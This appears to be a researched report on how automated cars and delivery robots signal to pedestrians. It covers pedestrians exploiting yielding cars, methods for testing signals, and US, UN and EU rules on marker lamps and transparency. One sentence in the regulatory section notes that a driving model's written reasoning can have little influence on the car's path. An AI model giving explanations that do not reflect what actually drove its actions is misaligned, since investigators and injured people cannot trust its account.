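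People can also exploit an accurate signal. If a lamp shows that a car is driving itself, and everyone knows that such cars always stop, pedestrians and drivers may push in front of it. In the extreme case, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem, a machine gives way so often that it makes no progress.

Some evidence of this behaviour comes from a game-like virtual-reality study by Şahin and colleagues, summarised by Wintersberger and colleagues, in which people jaywalked more often in front of automated vehicles, depending on the risk. *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* notes that people in field trials forced automated vehicles to give way and even threw rocks at them. People usually step out to save time, but throwing rocks is an attack, which a more assertive car would not prevent.

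In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested a small, real car that sometimes kept going instead of yielding, to give pedestrians a reason to take it seriously. The car carried a safety operator, and a model based on the game of chicken determined how often it yielded. The model measures both delays and collisions in seconds. If crossing first saves a pedestrian 2 seconds and they regard a collision as being as bad as losing 100 seconds, they should give way once the chance that the car keeps going exceeds 2 per cent (2 ÷ 100). If they regard a collision as only as bad as losing 3 seconds, that chance has to exceed 67 per cent (2 ÷ 3).

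Twenty-seven people each crossed in front of the car 20 times, and they behaved as if avoiding a collision was worth a delay of just 3 seconds. The car moved at 0.2 metres a second and could not legally hit anyone, so people may only have been avoiding an uncomfortably close encounter. Pedestrians won 57 per cent of the contested moments, but the operator kept adjusting the car's starting point to make the contest close, so the figure does not estimate how often pedestrians would win on real streets.

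The operator had to make three emergency stops, and all the participants involved said they were deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. This is direct evidence that people take more risks when they know something will stop the car for them. But keeping a small threat of collision is a poor remedy on a public street, because it also endangers children and blind people, who cannot judge what the car is doing and respond.

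These studies do not show that a marking causes the abuse, because none compared the same car with and without one. Knowing that a car is automated can also make people more careful. Of Holländer's 18 participants, four said they had waited longer to see whether the car would stop, and four said they had less confidence in it.

People also recognise many of these vehicles without a marker lamp. A robotaxi has sensors on its roof, a company name on its doors and often nobody at the wheel. Most of the people interviewed in the hidden-driver study at Stanford had noticed the empty seat. A would-be bully therefore learns little from a marker lamp on a robotaxi. He learns more from one on an ordinary-looking private car with a person in the driver's seat, so the case for leaving such a car unmarked is stronger.

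Leaving a car unmarked also withholds the information from everyone else. A pedestrian who sees someone in the driver's seat reading a phone would not know whether to worry. Where the law allows a marker lamp, it is better to use one and count how often people cut in front of marked and unmarked cars on the same streets. If it happens more often to marked cars, the company will know how much more often and can decide whether to keep the lamp.

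## Testing whether bystanders understand

The people who design a signal already know what it means, so they cannot judge whether strangers will understand it. They need to test it on people who do not know, starting where a mistake cannot hurt anyone:

1. Write down the message and the wrong readings that could get someone injured.
2. Ask people what the signal means, without explaining it first.
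3. Watch what people do in a simulator.
4. Repeat the encounters with a real machine on a closed site.
5. Observe people who meet the machine in public.

Each step costs more than the one before and can expose people to more risk, so designers should revise a signal that fails one step before testing it in the next.

### Deciding which mistakes matter

A light band that pulses when a car is stopping might be meant to say "this car is stopping and will stay stopped until you are clear". Someone who thinks the pulse means the car is for hire misunderstands it, but will probably still watch the car. Thinking that the cars in every lane are stopping, or that the car has detected everyone who can see the light, is more dangerous. A team should list the dangerous misunderstandings before it sees any answers, because afterwards it will be tempted to count an awkward answer as harmless.

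The team also has to choose which encounters to test. An earlier classification of traffic situations allows 373,248 combinations of factors such as right of way and speed. In *Standardized Test Procedure for External Human–Machine Interfaces of Automated Vehicles*, Kaß, Schoch and colleagues (2020) narrowed these down by removing manoeuvres that ordinary lamps already show, such as turning and reversing, and reducing the ways of meeting to three: head-on, from the side and merging. Adding speeds and types of road user gave 864 combinations, from which they removed the implausible ones. A team using the procedure then keeps those that its own vehicle could encounter.

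Some of these cuts go too far for a safety test. Kaß and colleagues leave out poor visibility because they consider it a question of seeing the signal rather than understanding it, but a pedestrian in the rain has to do both. They also assume that only one other road user is present.

Their example of how to set the starting distance contains an error. They allow four seconds before a cyclist at 17.5 km/h and a car at 30 km/h meet head-on, and calculate a distance of 33 metres. At those speeds the cyclist and car would together cover about 53 metres in four seconds, so a test that started them 33 metres apart would give participants only 2.5 seconds.

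### Asking what a signal means

Researchers often use the same experiment to test whether people understand a signal and how quickly they respond to it. Rouchitsas argues in *A Framework for Disentangling Efficiency from Effectiveness in External HMI Evaluation Procedures* (2025) that the two tests need opposite conditions.

| | Testing comprehension | Testing speed |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the signal first? | No | Yes |
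| Ask people to hurry? | No | Yes |
| Set a time limit? | No | Yes, a tight one |
| What to record | Wrong answers | Response times and mental effort |

If researchers explain a signal before testing whether people understand it, a correct answer shows only that people remember the explanation. If researchers ask people to answer quickly, a wrong answer could mean that someone misunderstood the signal or rushed. In a speed test, by contrast, everyone should already know the right answer, so that a delay reflects how long the signal takes to read.

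A pedestrian at a kerb has to understand an unfamiliar signal and act on it quickly, so good results in both tests do not guarantee safe behaviour. The separate tests still help designers find the fault. For example, if people misread a symbol even with unlimited time, making it larger will not help.

A comprehension test also has to stop participants from working out the answer from the car's movement. In the procedure Kaß and colleagues propose, the simulator screen goes blank after the signal comes on but before the car begins the manoeuvre. Participants then answer "What will the automated vehicle do next?" in their own words. The signal passes if at least 85 per cent of the answers are correct in every type of encounter.

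That pass mark counts all wrong answers equally. Yet a signal is dangerous if 15 per cent of people think a car is stopping when it is about to accelerate, and only unhelpful if the same share say they have no idea what it means. Dangerous misunderstandings therefore need a separate, much stricter limit.

Participants in this procedure have also seen the signal in every type of encounter before they take the comprehension test. Nobody has explained it to them, but they could have learned it by watching what the car did next. Testing after this exposure suits residents who will see the same robotaxis every day. A traveller who meets a robot once has no such practice, so researchers should test comprehension at the first encounter and again after practice.

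### Measuring what people do

Researchers mostly rely on five measures, each of which can mislead when used alone.

| Measure | Definition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Share of people who correctly say what the machine will do next | People who understand may still act unsafely |
| Time to decide | Seconds from a set event until a person starts to cross | A quick decision can be wrong |
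| Unsafe crossing | Share of encounters in which a person enters the machine's path with too little margin | Depends on the margin chosen |
| Gaze | Where a person looks and for how long | People can look at a signal without taking it in |
| Trust rating | How far a person says they trust the machine or its signal | High trust may be unjustified |

Studies can use the same name for different measurements. The Munich test with hidden drivers timed people from the moment the car began to brake, while one virtual-reality study timed them from when the car had stopped. Kaß and colleagues measure from when the participant first sees the car to when they reach the point where their path crosses the car's.

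The limit for an unsafe crossing varies even more. Kaß and colleagues count a crossing as critical when the vehicle comes within one metre of the person. A car at 50 km/h covers a metre in 0.07 seconds, so someone could pass this test after stepping out of the way at the last instant. The 1.5-second limit that Ye and colleagues used corresponds to about 21 metres at that speed. A team should set its limit in advance and report the full range of margins, so that others can apply a stricter limit.

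Gaze is the hardest measure to interpret. Kaß and colleagues count a signal as successful if it reduces the share of the encounter that people spend looking at the automated vehicle. People who look at the vehicle less may be checking the other lane, or they may have stopped checking whether it is slowing. Researchers can tell the difference only by recording where else people look and by including cars that do not stop in the test.

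### Scoring approval and safety separately

People can like a signal they do not understand. *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication* (Rouchitsas and Alm, 2019) describes a car-park study in which pedestrians met a car with a light display on its roof. They could not work out what the display meant and only partly trusted it, yet most considered external displays useful in general.

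Combining approval and safety in one score can therefore favour the more dangerous design, because any average lets higher approval offset people stepping in front of cars. Suppose 90 per cent of people like signal A but 6 per cent step out unsafely, while 70 per cent like signal B and nobody steps out unsafely. Averaging the share who like each signal with the share who act safely gives A 92 points and B 85.

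Kaß and colleagues avoid this by setting separate requirements for effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. However, they require at least 85 per cent of participants to rate the signal positively, which could exclude one that people understand but find dull. It makes more sense to require safe behaviour first and use ratings only to choose among the signals that pass.

### How the method affects the result

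Rouchitsas and Alm reviewed 20 experiments on signals for pedestrians and found that the conclusions depended on the method. The table shows the number of experiments in which they report that the signal had no effect on behaviour.

| Method | Experiments | No effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Real vehicle with a prototype signal | 5 | 2 |
| Photographs, drawings or video | 8 | 1 |
| Virtual reality | 7 | 0 |

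The virtual reality experiments gave the clearest positive results, with some benefit in all seven. Results with real vehicles were mixed. Results from screen experiments fell in between, although several of these only compared signals with one another.

Rouchitsas and Alm regard the virtual-reality results as good evidence of a benefit, because those experiments combined realistic scenes with tight control and mainly objective measures. To explain why two real-vehicle studies found no effect, they suggest that people were more cautious around real vehicles and that the real-vehicle studies relied more on ratings. That cannot be the whole explanation, because one of the two studies did measure decision times.

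Virtual streets may also make the signal seem more effective than it would be on a real street. The display is bright, there is little else to look at, and participants know they are there to judge the car. In at least two of the seven experiments, the task was to cross in front of a vehicle that was already giving way. The agreement among the experiments is weaker evidence than it appears, because they may share the same biases.

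Running the same experiment in several settings is the best way to separate the effect of the test method from the effect of the signal. *Comparison of Methods to Evaluate the Influence of an Automated Vehicle's Driving* did this with a car that used only its movement to show that it would let people cross. Participants encountered the car on video, in virtual reality or on a real road with a hidden driver, and pressed a button when they recognised what it was going to do. Recognition times and the share of correct answers differed between settings, so researchers should not use times measured in virtual reality directly in calculations about real streets.

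| Method | What it does well | How it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Video and photographs | Tests comprehension cheaply on hundreds of people | No danger, a fixed viewpoint, and online participants who may not pay attention |
| Virtual reality | Records walking, gaze and unsafe crossings without risk of injury | People know that no car can hit them, and the street is usually simpler than a real one |
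| Wizard-of-Oz | Shows reactions to a real vehicle in real light and weather | A person is driving, and safety rules limit what participants may do |
| Street observation | Shows what people do when nobody has given them a task | Researchers cannot control the encounter or know what each person was thinking |

Participants in Wizard-of-Oz studies, such as the hidden-driver experiments, do not always believe that the machine is controlling itself. In *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, 24 people on a closed road met an ordinary car and a supposedly automated one, and only about half thought the second car had ever driven itself. Most said its appearance had influenced them, but the smallest gap in which they would cross did not differ significantly between the two cars. Researchers should therefore ask participants afterwards who or what they thought was driving, and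 compare participants' answers with their behaviour.

Hidden drivers also cannot brake exactly the same way each time. Fuest, Michalowski and colleagues (2019), in *Reproducibility of Driving Profiles*, had a driver repeat set patterns of movement and checked how closely the driver followed them. Other researchers could do the same by recording the car's speed in every trial. Otherwise, if the driver brakes a little earlier when the signal is on, they will mistake the effect of the earlier braking for an effect of the signal.

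Once a machine is in public service, researchers can study it without a hidden driver. They can compare how people behave before and after a change. *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Automated Vehicles in Shared Spaces* describes a study that compared video of Exhibition Road in London from before and after planners turned it into a shared space, and found that pedestrians crossed in shorter gaps between vehicles afterwards. Differences in the season or in who uses the street can also affect a simple before-and-after comparison. A company could reduce this problem by switching a car's signal on and off on randomly chosen days at the same crossing, provided the car is safe without it.

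### Comparisons that experiments leave out

The most basic control condition is the same vehicle making the same movements without the signal, since otherwise a difference in braking could explain the result.

Tests also need cars that do not yield, because otherwise someone who walks out every time without looking gets a perfect score. Colley and colleagues defend testing only yielding cars, arguing that a car's intention is most ambiguous when it slows down. Such tests are good for finding where a signal might help, but they cannot show whether people will step out in front of a car that keeps going. Some of the non-yielding cars should slow for another reason, such as a turn, because it is easy to tell that a car that never slows is not yielding.

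The team should add other road users to the test, because they make it harder in ways that bystanders face on a real street. These should include a second pedestrian for whom the car is actually stopping, a car in the next lane that keeps going, and vehicles without signals.

Showing people a signal repeatedly can also distort the results. In an experiment that Rouchitsas and Alm describe, people watched videos of a car with a green brake light on the front. The light helped them notice braking sooner, but once they were used to it, they became slower to notice braking when the light was missing. Comparing responses with and without the light can therefore overstate its benefit, because some of the difference comes from this slowing.

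In the procedure by Kaß and colleagues, all participants practise with the car's signal before the main test. Half then begin the test with the signal and half without it, but neither order shows how people respond when they have never seen the signal. The comparison therefore needs a separate group that meets only the car without the signal.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose 60 people take part in a test and none of them makes a dangerous mistake. The true rate could still be about 5 per cent. If 5 per cent of the public would misread the signal dangerously, the chance of picking 60 people who all read it safely is:

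0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046, or 4.6 per cent

The test has only just ruled out a dangerous misreading rate of 5 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. When nobody makes a dangerous misreading, the highest plausible rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of people tested. Ruling out a rate of 1 per cent therefore takes about 300 people with no dangerous misreadings, and more if any occur.

| Dangerous misreadings observed | People needed to rule out 5% | People needed to rule out 1% |
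|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

Kaß and colleagues require all 20 participants to keep a safe distance from a car that does not yield. Even if all 20 do so, up to 14 per cent of the public could still fail. The rule comes from a code of practice and is meant to show that at least 85 per cent of people would pass, which is a low standard for avoiding a collision. Kaß and colleagues also cite a recommendation to recruit five people from each of four age groups. If none of the five people in the oldest group makes a dangerous mistake, the true rate of such mistakes in that age group could still be as high as 45 per cent.

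The calculation is valid only if participants are a random sample of the people who will meet the machine. Results from 300 engineering students cannot show how safely children or older people will react. Testing 30 people ten times each is also no substitute for testing 300 people, because someone who misreads the signal once is likely to do so again.

No practical experiment can rule out errors much rarer than 1 per cent, which would still add up across a large fleet. The company therefore has to keep counting unsafe crossings after launch, when there are enough encounters to reveal these rarer errors.

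### What changes with familiarity

New machines attract attention that fades as people get used to them. Someone who meets a robot for the first time may stop to study its lights, so a short trial can overestimate how many people notice a signal. It can also underestimate how well people will understand the signal after a month of seeing what the robot does after giving it.

Research on these changes is scarce. Tran and colleagues found only 13 publications on familiarity, novelty or how common signals are, and 14 on malfunctions, misleading signals and overtrust. They call for longer studies in real traffic.

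In 2020, Faas and colleagues reported one of the first studies of lasting effects. Thirty-four pedestrians watched videos of self-driving vehicles in three separate sessions. The benefits of the vehicles' signals for acceptance and user experience lasted, and the signals' effects on safety ratings, trust, reliance and how soon people decided to cross grew over time. The initial benefits were therefore not just a novelty effect. But growing reliance is good only if the signals are reliable, and three sessions of video cannot show how people would behave after a year of encountering real cars.

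The airport trial of front brake lights lasted months, but it used questionnaires, so it could not show whether staff behaved more safely. A better long-term study would film the same crossings in the first week, after three months and after a year. It would count how many people step out before the car has clearly slowed, and compare that count with the count at similar crossings where the cars have no signal.

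### Efforts to agree on a test

Researchers cannot easily compare signals if every team uses its own street, instructions and measures. Tran and colleagues found 67 publications on research methods such as simulators, measurements and test procedures, but they found no procedure that the whole field uses.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has begun work on the problem. Its *Road vehicles — Ergonomic design guidance for external visual communication from automated vehicles* (2025) covers fully driverless vehicles, but less than one of its 58 pages is about evaluation. A separate ISO project, *Road Vehicles -- Methods for evaluating other road user behavior*, covers how to study people's behaviour around vehicles that communicate with them. Tran and colleagues list it as registered in 2021.

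A common test would be most useful if every study used the same encounters, no-signal comparison and definition of an unsafe crossing. It should allow different equipment, since a small robot maker may not have a driving simulator. Every report should state how many people took part, what the researchers told them and how many made each dangerous mistake.

### Studying people who have not agreed to take part

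Unlike laboratory participants, pedestrians who happen to walk past a test car have no chance to read a consent form or leave the study. Asking for consent beforehand would change the behaviour researchers want to see, so researchers who use hidden drivers usually explain the deception only afterwards.

In the United States, federal research rules let an ethics board waive consent only if the study poses no more than minimal risk, could not practicably be done without the waiver, and does not harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers should also tell participants about the study afterwards. These rules mainly cover federally supported research, so a company testing its own robots may have no legal duty to ask a board. It should still get an independent review, because bystanders face the same risk whoever funds the study.

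A public trial should expose people only to encounters that would be acceptable in ordinary service. Researchers can film a car that correctly signals that it is stopping, but they should test false signals, or a car that appears not to yield to someone in its path, only in a simulator. *Comparison of Methods to Evaluate the Influence of an Automated Vehicle's Driving* did not let people cross in front of the real car in its hidden-driver part, even though they had consented to participate. Someone outside the design team should have the authority to end a public trial, based on near-miss limits that the team sets before it starts.

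Cameras need separate safeguards. Because there were no signs near the robotic bins in Manhattan, people wondered who was filming them. Researchers can post a notice that states who is recording, why, and how to have footage deleted, without explaining what a signal means. They should blur faces early and delete the original video once they no longer need it. Children and people who cannot give informed consent will also appear in the footage, so an adult's willingness to be filmed does not cover everyone in it.

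Explaining the study to bystanders afterwards is difficult. In Nottingham, far more pedestrians appeared in the video than answered the survey, so an explanation given with the survey would have missed most of them. Posters at the site and a public web page would reach more people. Researchers should use these to state plainly that a person was driving, because someone who saw the "driverless" car give way may otherwise expect a real one to do the same.

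## Meeting the law and the standards

A signal that does well in every test can still be illegal, because governments decide which lamps a road vehicle may carry and what colours they may be. They wrote most of these rules for cars with human drivers and have only recently begun to adapt them. On 23 October 2026 NHTSA proposed a new kind of lamp to show that a car is driving itself.

### The US proposal for cyan lamps

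The proposal would amend Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 108, the US rule for vehicle lamps and reflectors. Manufacturers could fit four to eight cyan marker lamps on an automated vehicle, with one or two on the front, the back and each side. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps When Occupants Aren’t Expected to Monitor* (2026), the lamps would have to be at least 15 inches (38 centimetres) above the ground, shine steadily, and switch on and off together. They could come on only while the automated system was driving and the people inside did not have to watch the road.

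Potter reports in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* that a car could not carry any cyan lights beyond this arrangement. That would rule out a favourite design in research, a cyan band that pulses when the car gives way. To signal yielding, a manufacturer would have to use another colour, a display or clear braking. The restriction would benefit pedestrians, who could learn that cyan only ever means the car is automated, not that it is safe to cross.

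NHTSA wants police and other road users to be able to tell automated cars from human-driven ones. It also wants to avoid a patchwork of different lamps that could confuse or distract people, as Claims Journal's *Green-Blue Lights on the Road Could Soon Mean a Driverless Car* (2026) reports. Dow (2026), in *NHTSA proposes cyan lights for robotaxis, following Mercedes/China*, gives the example of rescuers who find a car with an empty driver's seat. If they know the car was driving itself, they don't have to search for a missing driver. The lamp would help only if it was still lit when they arrived.

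In September 2025 NHTSA also announced plans to revise the lamp standard, along with those for gear selection, defrosting and windscreen wipers, as part of a wider effort to remove obstacles to cars without manual controls. The new proposal would apply some requirements for turn-signal, hazard-light and headlamp controls only to vehicles that a person can drive manually.

EconoTimes reports that NHTSA has not estimated the safety benefit of the lamps and considers the available information insufficient to justify requiring them. This caution is reasonable because a marker lamp shows a car's state, and pedestrians can mistake such a signal on a slowing car for a sign that it is yielding.

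Because the lamps would be optional, a car without one could still be driving itself. A pedestrian could therefore learn something from a lit lamp but very little from its absence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 cars on a street are automated and half of those have the lamps. Then 950 cars pass without a cyan light, and 50 of them, or one in 19, have no human driver.

How much a lit lamp adds depends on the vehicle.

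| Vehicle | Lamp under the proposal | What a pedestrian learns |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi with an empty driver's seat | On, if fitted | Little that they could not already see |
| Private car whose driver may look away | On, if fitted | The person at the wheel may not be watching |
| Private car with driver assistance that the driver must supervise | Off | Nothing, but the driver should be watching |
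| Empty car that a remote worker is steering | Probably off | Nothing about the remote worker |

On a plain reading, the lamp is lit only when the automated system is in control, so it would probably be off in an empty Tesla driven remotely by one of the company's staff. The lamp would also stay off while a Tesla owner used the company's Full Self-Driving system, which Dow classes as driver assistance because the driver is still responsible.

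Early responses have focused on who benefits. Carter (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, objects that only Tesla has a car without a steering wheel. Zoox's robotaxi has none either, so the changes would help at least one competitor. Targeted News Service lists a supporting comment from CyberCabbie Fleet Operations, a company whose name suggests a commercial interest. Neither response addresses whether pedestrians will understand the lamp.

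The notice appeared in the Federal Register on 26 October, and PRIA's *NHTSA Revives Rules for Car Bulb Size Reporting* lists it as document 2026-21794. The comment period ended on 25 November. Such proposals often take several months or longer to become final, so manufacturers cannot yet rely on the specification.

### Turquoise lamps in Germany, the United States and China

Mercedes-Benz tried the idea first. Its Drive Pilot system drives the car in certain conditions and lets the driver look away, but the driver must take over when alerted. This is level 3 automation. A level 4 car can drive within set conditions without a person ready to take over, and a level 5 car can do so anywhere.

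In December 2023 Mercedes-Benz announced that California and Nevada had approved turquoise lamps for cars using its automated driving system. These were the world's first such approvals, according to Electronic Design's *How to Tell When a Mercedes-Benz Vehicle is Driving Itself* (2024). Potter reports that tests in the two states ran from 2023 to 2025.

Mercedes-Benz (2023) argues that other road users can detect turquoise quickly and will not confuse it with traffic lights or emergency lights. The company also cites studies in which turquoise did better than other colours on almost every measure. However, the manufacturer is summarising evidence to support its own choice, and other researchers have found that people confuse some shades of cyan with green.

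We can learn little about pedestrians from the lamps on Drive Pilot cars, because the system drives on motorways, where nobody should be crossing on foot. In Germany, where Mercedes-Benz limits the lamps to test vehicles, the latest version drives at up to 95 km/h in the right-hand lane. The lamps are more useful to a police officer who sees a driver reading at the wheel and needs to know whether the car is driving itself.

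In China, at least one company has put similar lamps on its robotaxis. A writer at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society photographed one from behind but did not know whether the lamp stayed on when a person was driving. If it did, pedestrians could tell from the lamp what type of vehicle it was, but not who was in control at that moment. Potter reports that China is studying similar ways to identify cars with higher levels of automation.

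### Drafting a UN rule

Most countries outside the United States base their vehicle-lighting rules on United Nations regulations. Under a 1958 agreement, members including the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom can approve vehicles to shared UN Regulations and recognise one another's approvals. The United States belongs only to a 1998 agreement, whose global technical regulations do not take effect in a country until it puts them into its own law.

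In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted a framework for automated driving. The framework includes safety management throughout a system's life, validation criteria and monitoring after launch, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* (2026). NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft global technical regulation to inform the US position and possible domestic rules.

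Rules for marker lamps are being developed separately and have fallen behind. At an October 2025 session recorded in TF AVSR's *Automated Driving Systems Marker Lamp* (2025), experts from France, Japan and the European parts industry supported lamps visible from every side, so that pedestrians and other road users could see them, not only the police. Japan's expert urged the lighting group to have its regulation ready by mid-2026, when the wider automated-driving regulation was due.

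According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Autonomous Vehicle Signalling Requirements* (2026), the task force still had many points to settle by March 2026, including whether the lamps comply with the Vienna Convention, an international treaty on road traffic, and whether a roof lamp could be an alternative. Roof placement matters to pedestrians because any parked car hides a lamp 38 centimetres above the ground.

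In June, GTB, an international group of vehicle-lighting experts, circulated draft specifications that made the lamps mandatory. In September, GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026) set requirements only for lamps that manufacturers choose to fit, and included a tentative statement that countries could still prohibit them. A separate proposal from the same month, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026), lists social acceptance, traffic enforcement and clear passage for emergency vehicles as reasons for the lamps.

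| | US proposal | UN drafts and proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory? | No | Yes in June, no in September |
| Position | Front, rear and both sides | Front and rear, with sides optional in one September proposal |
| Minimum height | 38 cm | 25 cm in the June draft |
| Changes in brightness | Steady | Steady, but dimmer at night |
| Switching | All lamps together | One side may go off while its turn signal is on |

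These details could matter to a company that sells the same car in several markets. A lamp that turns off while the turn signal beside it flashes would fit the September UN proposal but break the US requirement that all the lamps switch together. A company could probably satisfy both by keeping the lamps away from the turn signals and fitting them on all four sides.

The June draft allows front marker lamps of 50 to 300 candela (a measure of brightness in a given direction) by day and 10 to 125 candela at night. UN rules require a daytime running lamp to reach at least 400 candela along its main axis. Even the brightest permitted marker lamp would be dimmer than the white daytime running lamps beside it, so a pedestrian looking at an approaching car in sunshine might not notice it.

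The work is continuing, and GlobalAutoRegs lists a task-force meeting for 26 November 2026 with the marker lamps and a questionnaire from China on the agenda. If the UN adopts a regulation, it could become EU law, because under a decision published by EUR-Lex, the UN vehicle regulations it covers, including those on lighting, will bind the Union. Whether a car with the lamps lit could cross a border would then depend on the clause that lets countries prohibit them.

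Adding other signals would be harder. UN Regulation 48 governs which lamps a car carries and where, and even a light that shows the state of an electric car's battery may need an amendment. Driving Vision News (2025) lists a draft to introduce such an "energy status indicator", which experts had sent back for more work. However, TF AVSR's *TF AVRS Status report* (2025) records that in October 2025 the lighting group approved changes to Regulations 45 and 48 to accommodate automated driving, with a final decision due in June 2026.

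UN rules also allow headlamps to project only white symbols onto the road, and these are meant to assist the driver. A coloured crosswalk projected for a pedestrian would not qualify.

### Status, intention and reasons

The Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, another UN body, recommends that level 4 and 5 vehicles give other road users "sufficient information about their status and intention", Stanford CIS reports. A marker lamp shows only status, but braking, turn signals or a yielding signal could show intention. This is only a recommendation, though, and it does not cover the reasons for a vehicle's actions.

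UN regulators have come closest to addressing the reasons for a vehicle's decisions in a discussion about Regulation 185, which covers automated driving. The discussion concerns "end-to-end" systems, in which a single neural network turns sensor data into driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, participants agreed that explainability matters and that the existing framework generally works for such systems. Japan proposed exploring explainability as a basis for finding and correcting the root cause of a failure, which could lead to amendments or new guidance.

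An explanation for this purpose would go to engineers and regulators, who have days or months to study it. It would also help bystanders indirectly, because a company that must find the true cause of a failure needs records that are good enough to explain it to an injured person. Regulators should not accept a driving model's own written reasoning as that explanation, because experiments have shown that such text can have little influence on the car's path.

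### What the voluntary standards ask

Standards bodies have moved faster than governments, but companies can ignore their documents unless a law or contract refers to them.

The US proposal draws on *SAE J3134*, a recommended practice from the engineering association SAE International. The practice describes turquoise marker lamps that show when an automated driving system is active, but not the vehicle's intended movement. Electronic Design notes that studies suggest road users want lamps to show both.

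ISO's 2025 guidance, *ISO/PAS 23735*, covers the design of external visual messages from driverless vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), an interim document that ISO must replace or withdraw within six years. The guidance can help a team make a message easier to see, but a manufacturer can follow it without promising pedestrians any particular information. Its title mentions only visual communication, so a company has to look elsewhere for help with sounds for blind people.

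The marker-lamp rules above apply to road vehicles and don't cover pavement robots. The *ISO 4448* series is meant to fill part of that gap. It deals with "public-area mobile robots", including delivery robots, and ISO plans parts on how they should behave around pedestrians. The first part, from 2024, is a technical report that gives an overview and sets no requirements. A city that wants robots to carry a fleet number or keep off kerb ramps still has to write those conditions into its own permits.

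*IEEE 7001-2021*, from the engineering association IEEE, is the only one of these standards that makes transparency measurable. It sets levels from 0 (no transparency) to 5, with separate scales for the general public and bystanders, for users, and for professional groups such as safety certifiers and accident investigators. A company can therefore score high on the scale for investigators but low on the one for the public and bystanders.

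The users' scale comes closest to covering explanations. At level 3, a user can ask the system why it has just done something and get a brief answer straight away. At level 4, they can also ask what it would do in a given situation. The scale for the public mainly concerns warning people that an autonomous system is present and telling them what data it collects. This division makes sense for a car moving at 50 km/h, because nobody outside has time to ask a question, but it makes less sense for a delivery robot that has blocked a pavement for ten minutes, when a passer-by has as much reason to ask as the customer waiting for the food.

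Because the standard sets no universal minimum level, a buyer or regulator has to specify the level it wants, and an assessor can then check whether the machine reaches it. A city, for example, could require a high level on the bystander scale before letting a company run robots on its pavements.

### What the EU AI Act gives a bystander

The EU's AI Act has a reputation as a transparency law, but someone who meets an automated car gets very little from it.

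Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. Providers must make this clear by the first interaction, in a form that meets accessibility rules. The duty does not apply when the use of AI would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect".

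Software that drives a car mostly falls outside this duty. The Act leaves high-risk AI in certain products, including motor vehicles and aircraft, to the laws that already govern those products. Only a few of the Act's own articles apply to such AI, and Article 50 is not one of them. When the European Commission writes new vehicle rules, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account, but those requirements cover matters such as records, human oversight and instructions for the organisation using the system. None of them gives a pedestrian a right to information. A separate chatbot that spoke to people outside a car might still come under Article 50 if it had no safety function.

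A delivery or cleaning robot is not normally a type-approved motor vehicle, so the vehicle exclusion doesn't cover it. Article 50 then applies only if the robot "interacts directly" with the people around it. A robot that asks pedestrians to let it pass probably does, while one that silently drives round them may not. A provider could also argue that a wheeled box with nobody near it is obviously a machine. If the duty applies, a label reading "AI-controlled robot" might satisfy it without revealing who owns the robot, where it is going or why it has stopped.

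Another part of Article 50 suits bystanders better because it protects people who are merely exposed to a system. Organisations that use AI to recognise emotions or sort people by biometric features must generally inform everyone exposed to it. This would apply to a robot that judged people's moods from their faces, but not to one that detected people only to avoid colliding with them.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 seems more promising. It lets people ask the organisation using a high-risk system to explain the system's role in a decision about them and the main elements of that decision. The right has three limits:

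- The system must be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which covers areas such as hiring, credit and policing. Steering a car or a delivery robot is not on it.
- The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- The right leaves out the part of the list on critical infrastructure, which includes safety systems for managing road traffic.

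A pedestrian therefore cannot use Article 86 to make a robotaxi company explain why its car braked late. Even an AI system that a city uses as a safety component in traffic management is exempt. For systems that do qualify, the right will have little practical effect for a while. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

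Under EU data-protection law, a company that films identifiable people generally has to tell them who it is and why it is filming, and they can ask for a copy of their data. This can help a bystander find out who runs a robot, but a copy of the video does not show what the software did.

### Which questions the rules answer

Regulators have concentrated on one of the five questions that bystanders ask, which is whether a machine is in control. One likely reason is that a laboratory can check a marker lamp's colour, height and brightness without examining the driving software. To check a stated reason for a car's decision, an inspector would need the car's records and a way to rerun the decision with the supposed cause removed. Police also have a clear use for a marker lamp, and regulators have given them some of the attention that pedestrians might otherwise have received.

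The only signals a car must give about what it will do next are still those designed for human drivers, such as turn signals and brake lamps. Brake lamps face backwards, so a pedestrian in front of the car cannot see them. The table leaves out the ISO documents because they do not require a manufacturer to answer any particular question.

| Rule or standard | Is a machine in control? | Has it noticed me? | What will it do next? | Why is it doing that? | Who answers for it? |
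|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rules on turn signals and brake lamps | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| US marker-lamp proposal | Yes, if fitted | No | No | No | No |
| UN marker-lamp draft, September 2026 | Yes, if fitted and allowed | No | No | No | No |
| SAE J3134 (voluntary) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| UN road-safety forum's recommendation | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Explainability discussion on UN Regulation 185 | No | No | No | Perhaps, for investigators | No |
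| IEEE 7001-2021 (voluntary) | Yes, for bystanders | No | Partly, for users | Yes, for users | Partly, about data |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | For some robots, seldom for cars | No | No | No | No |
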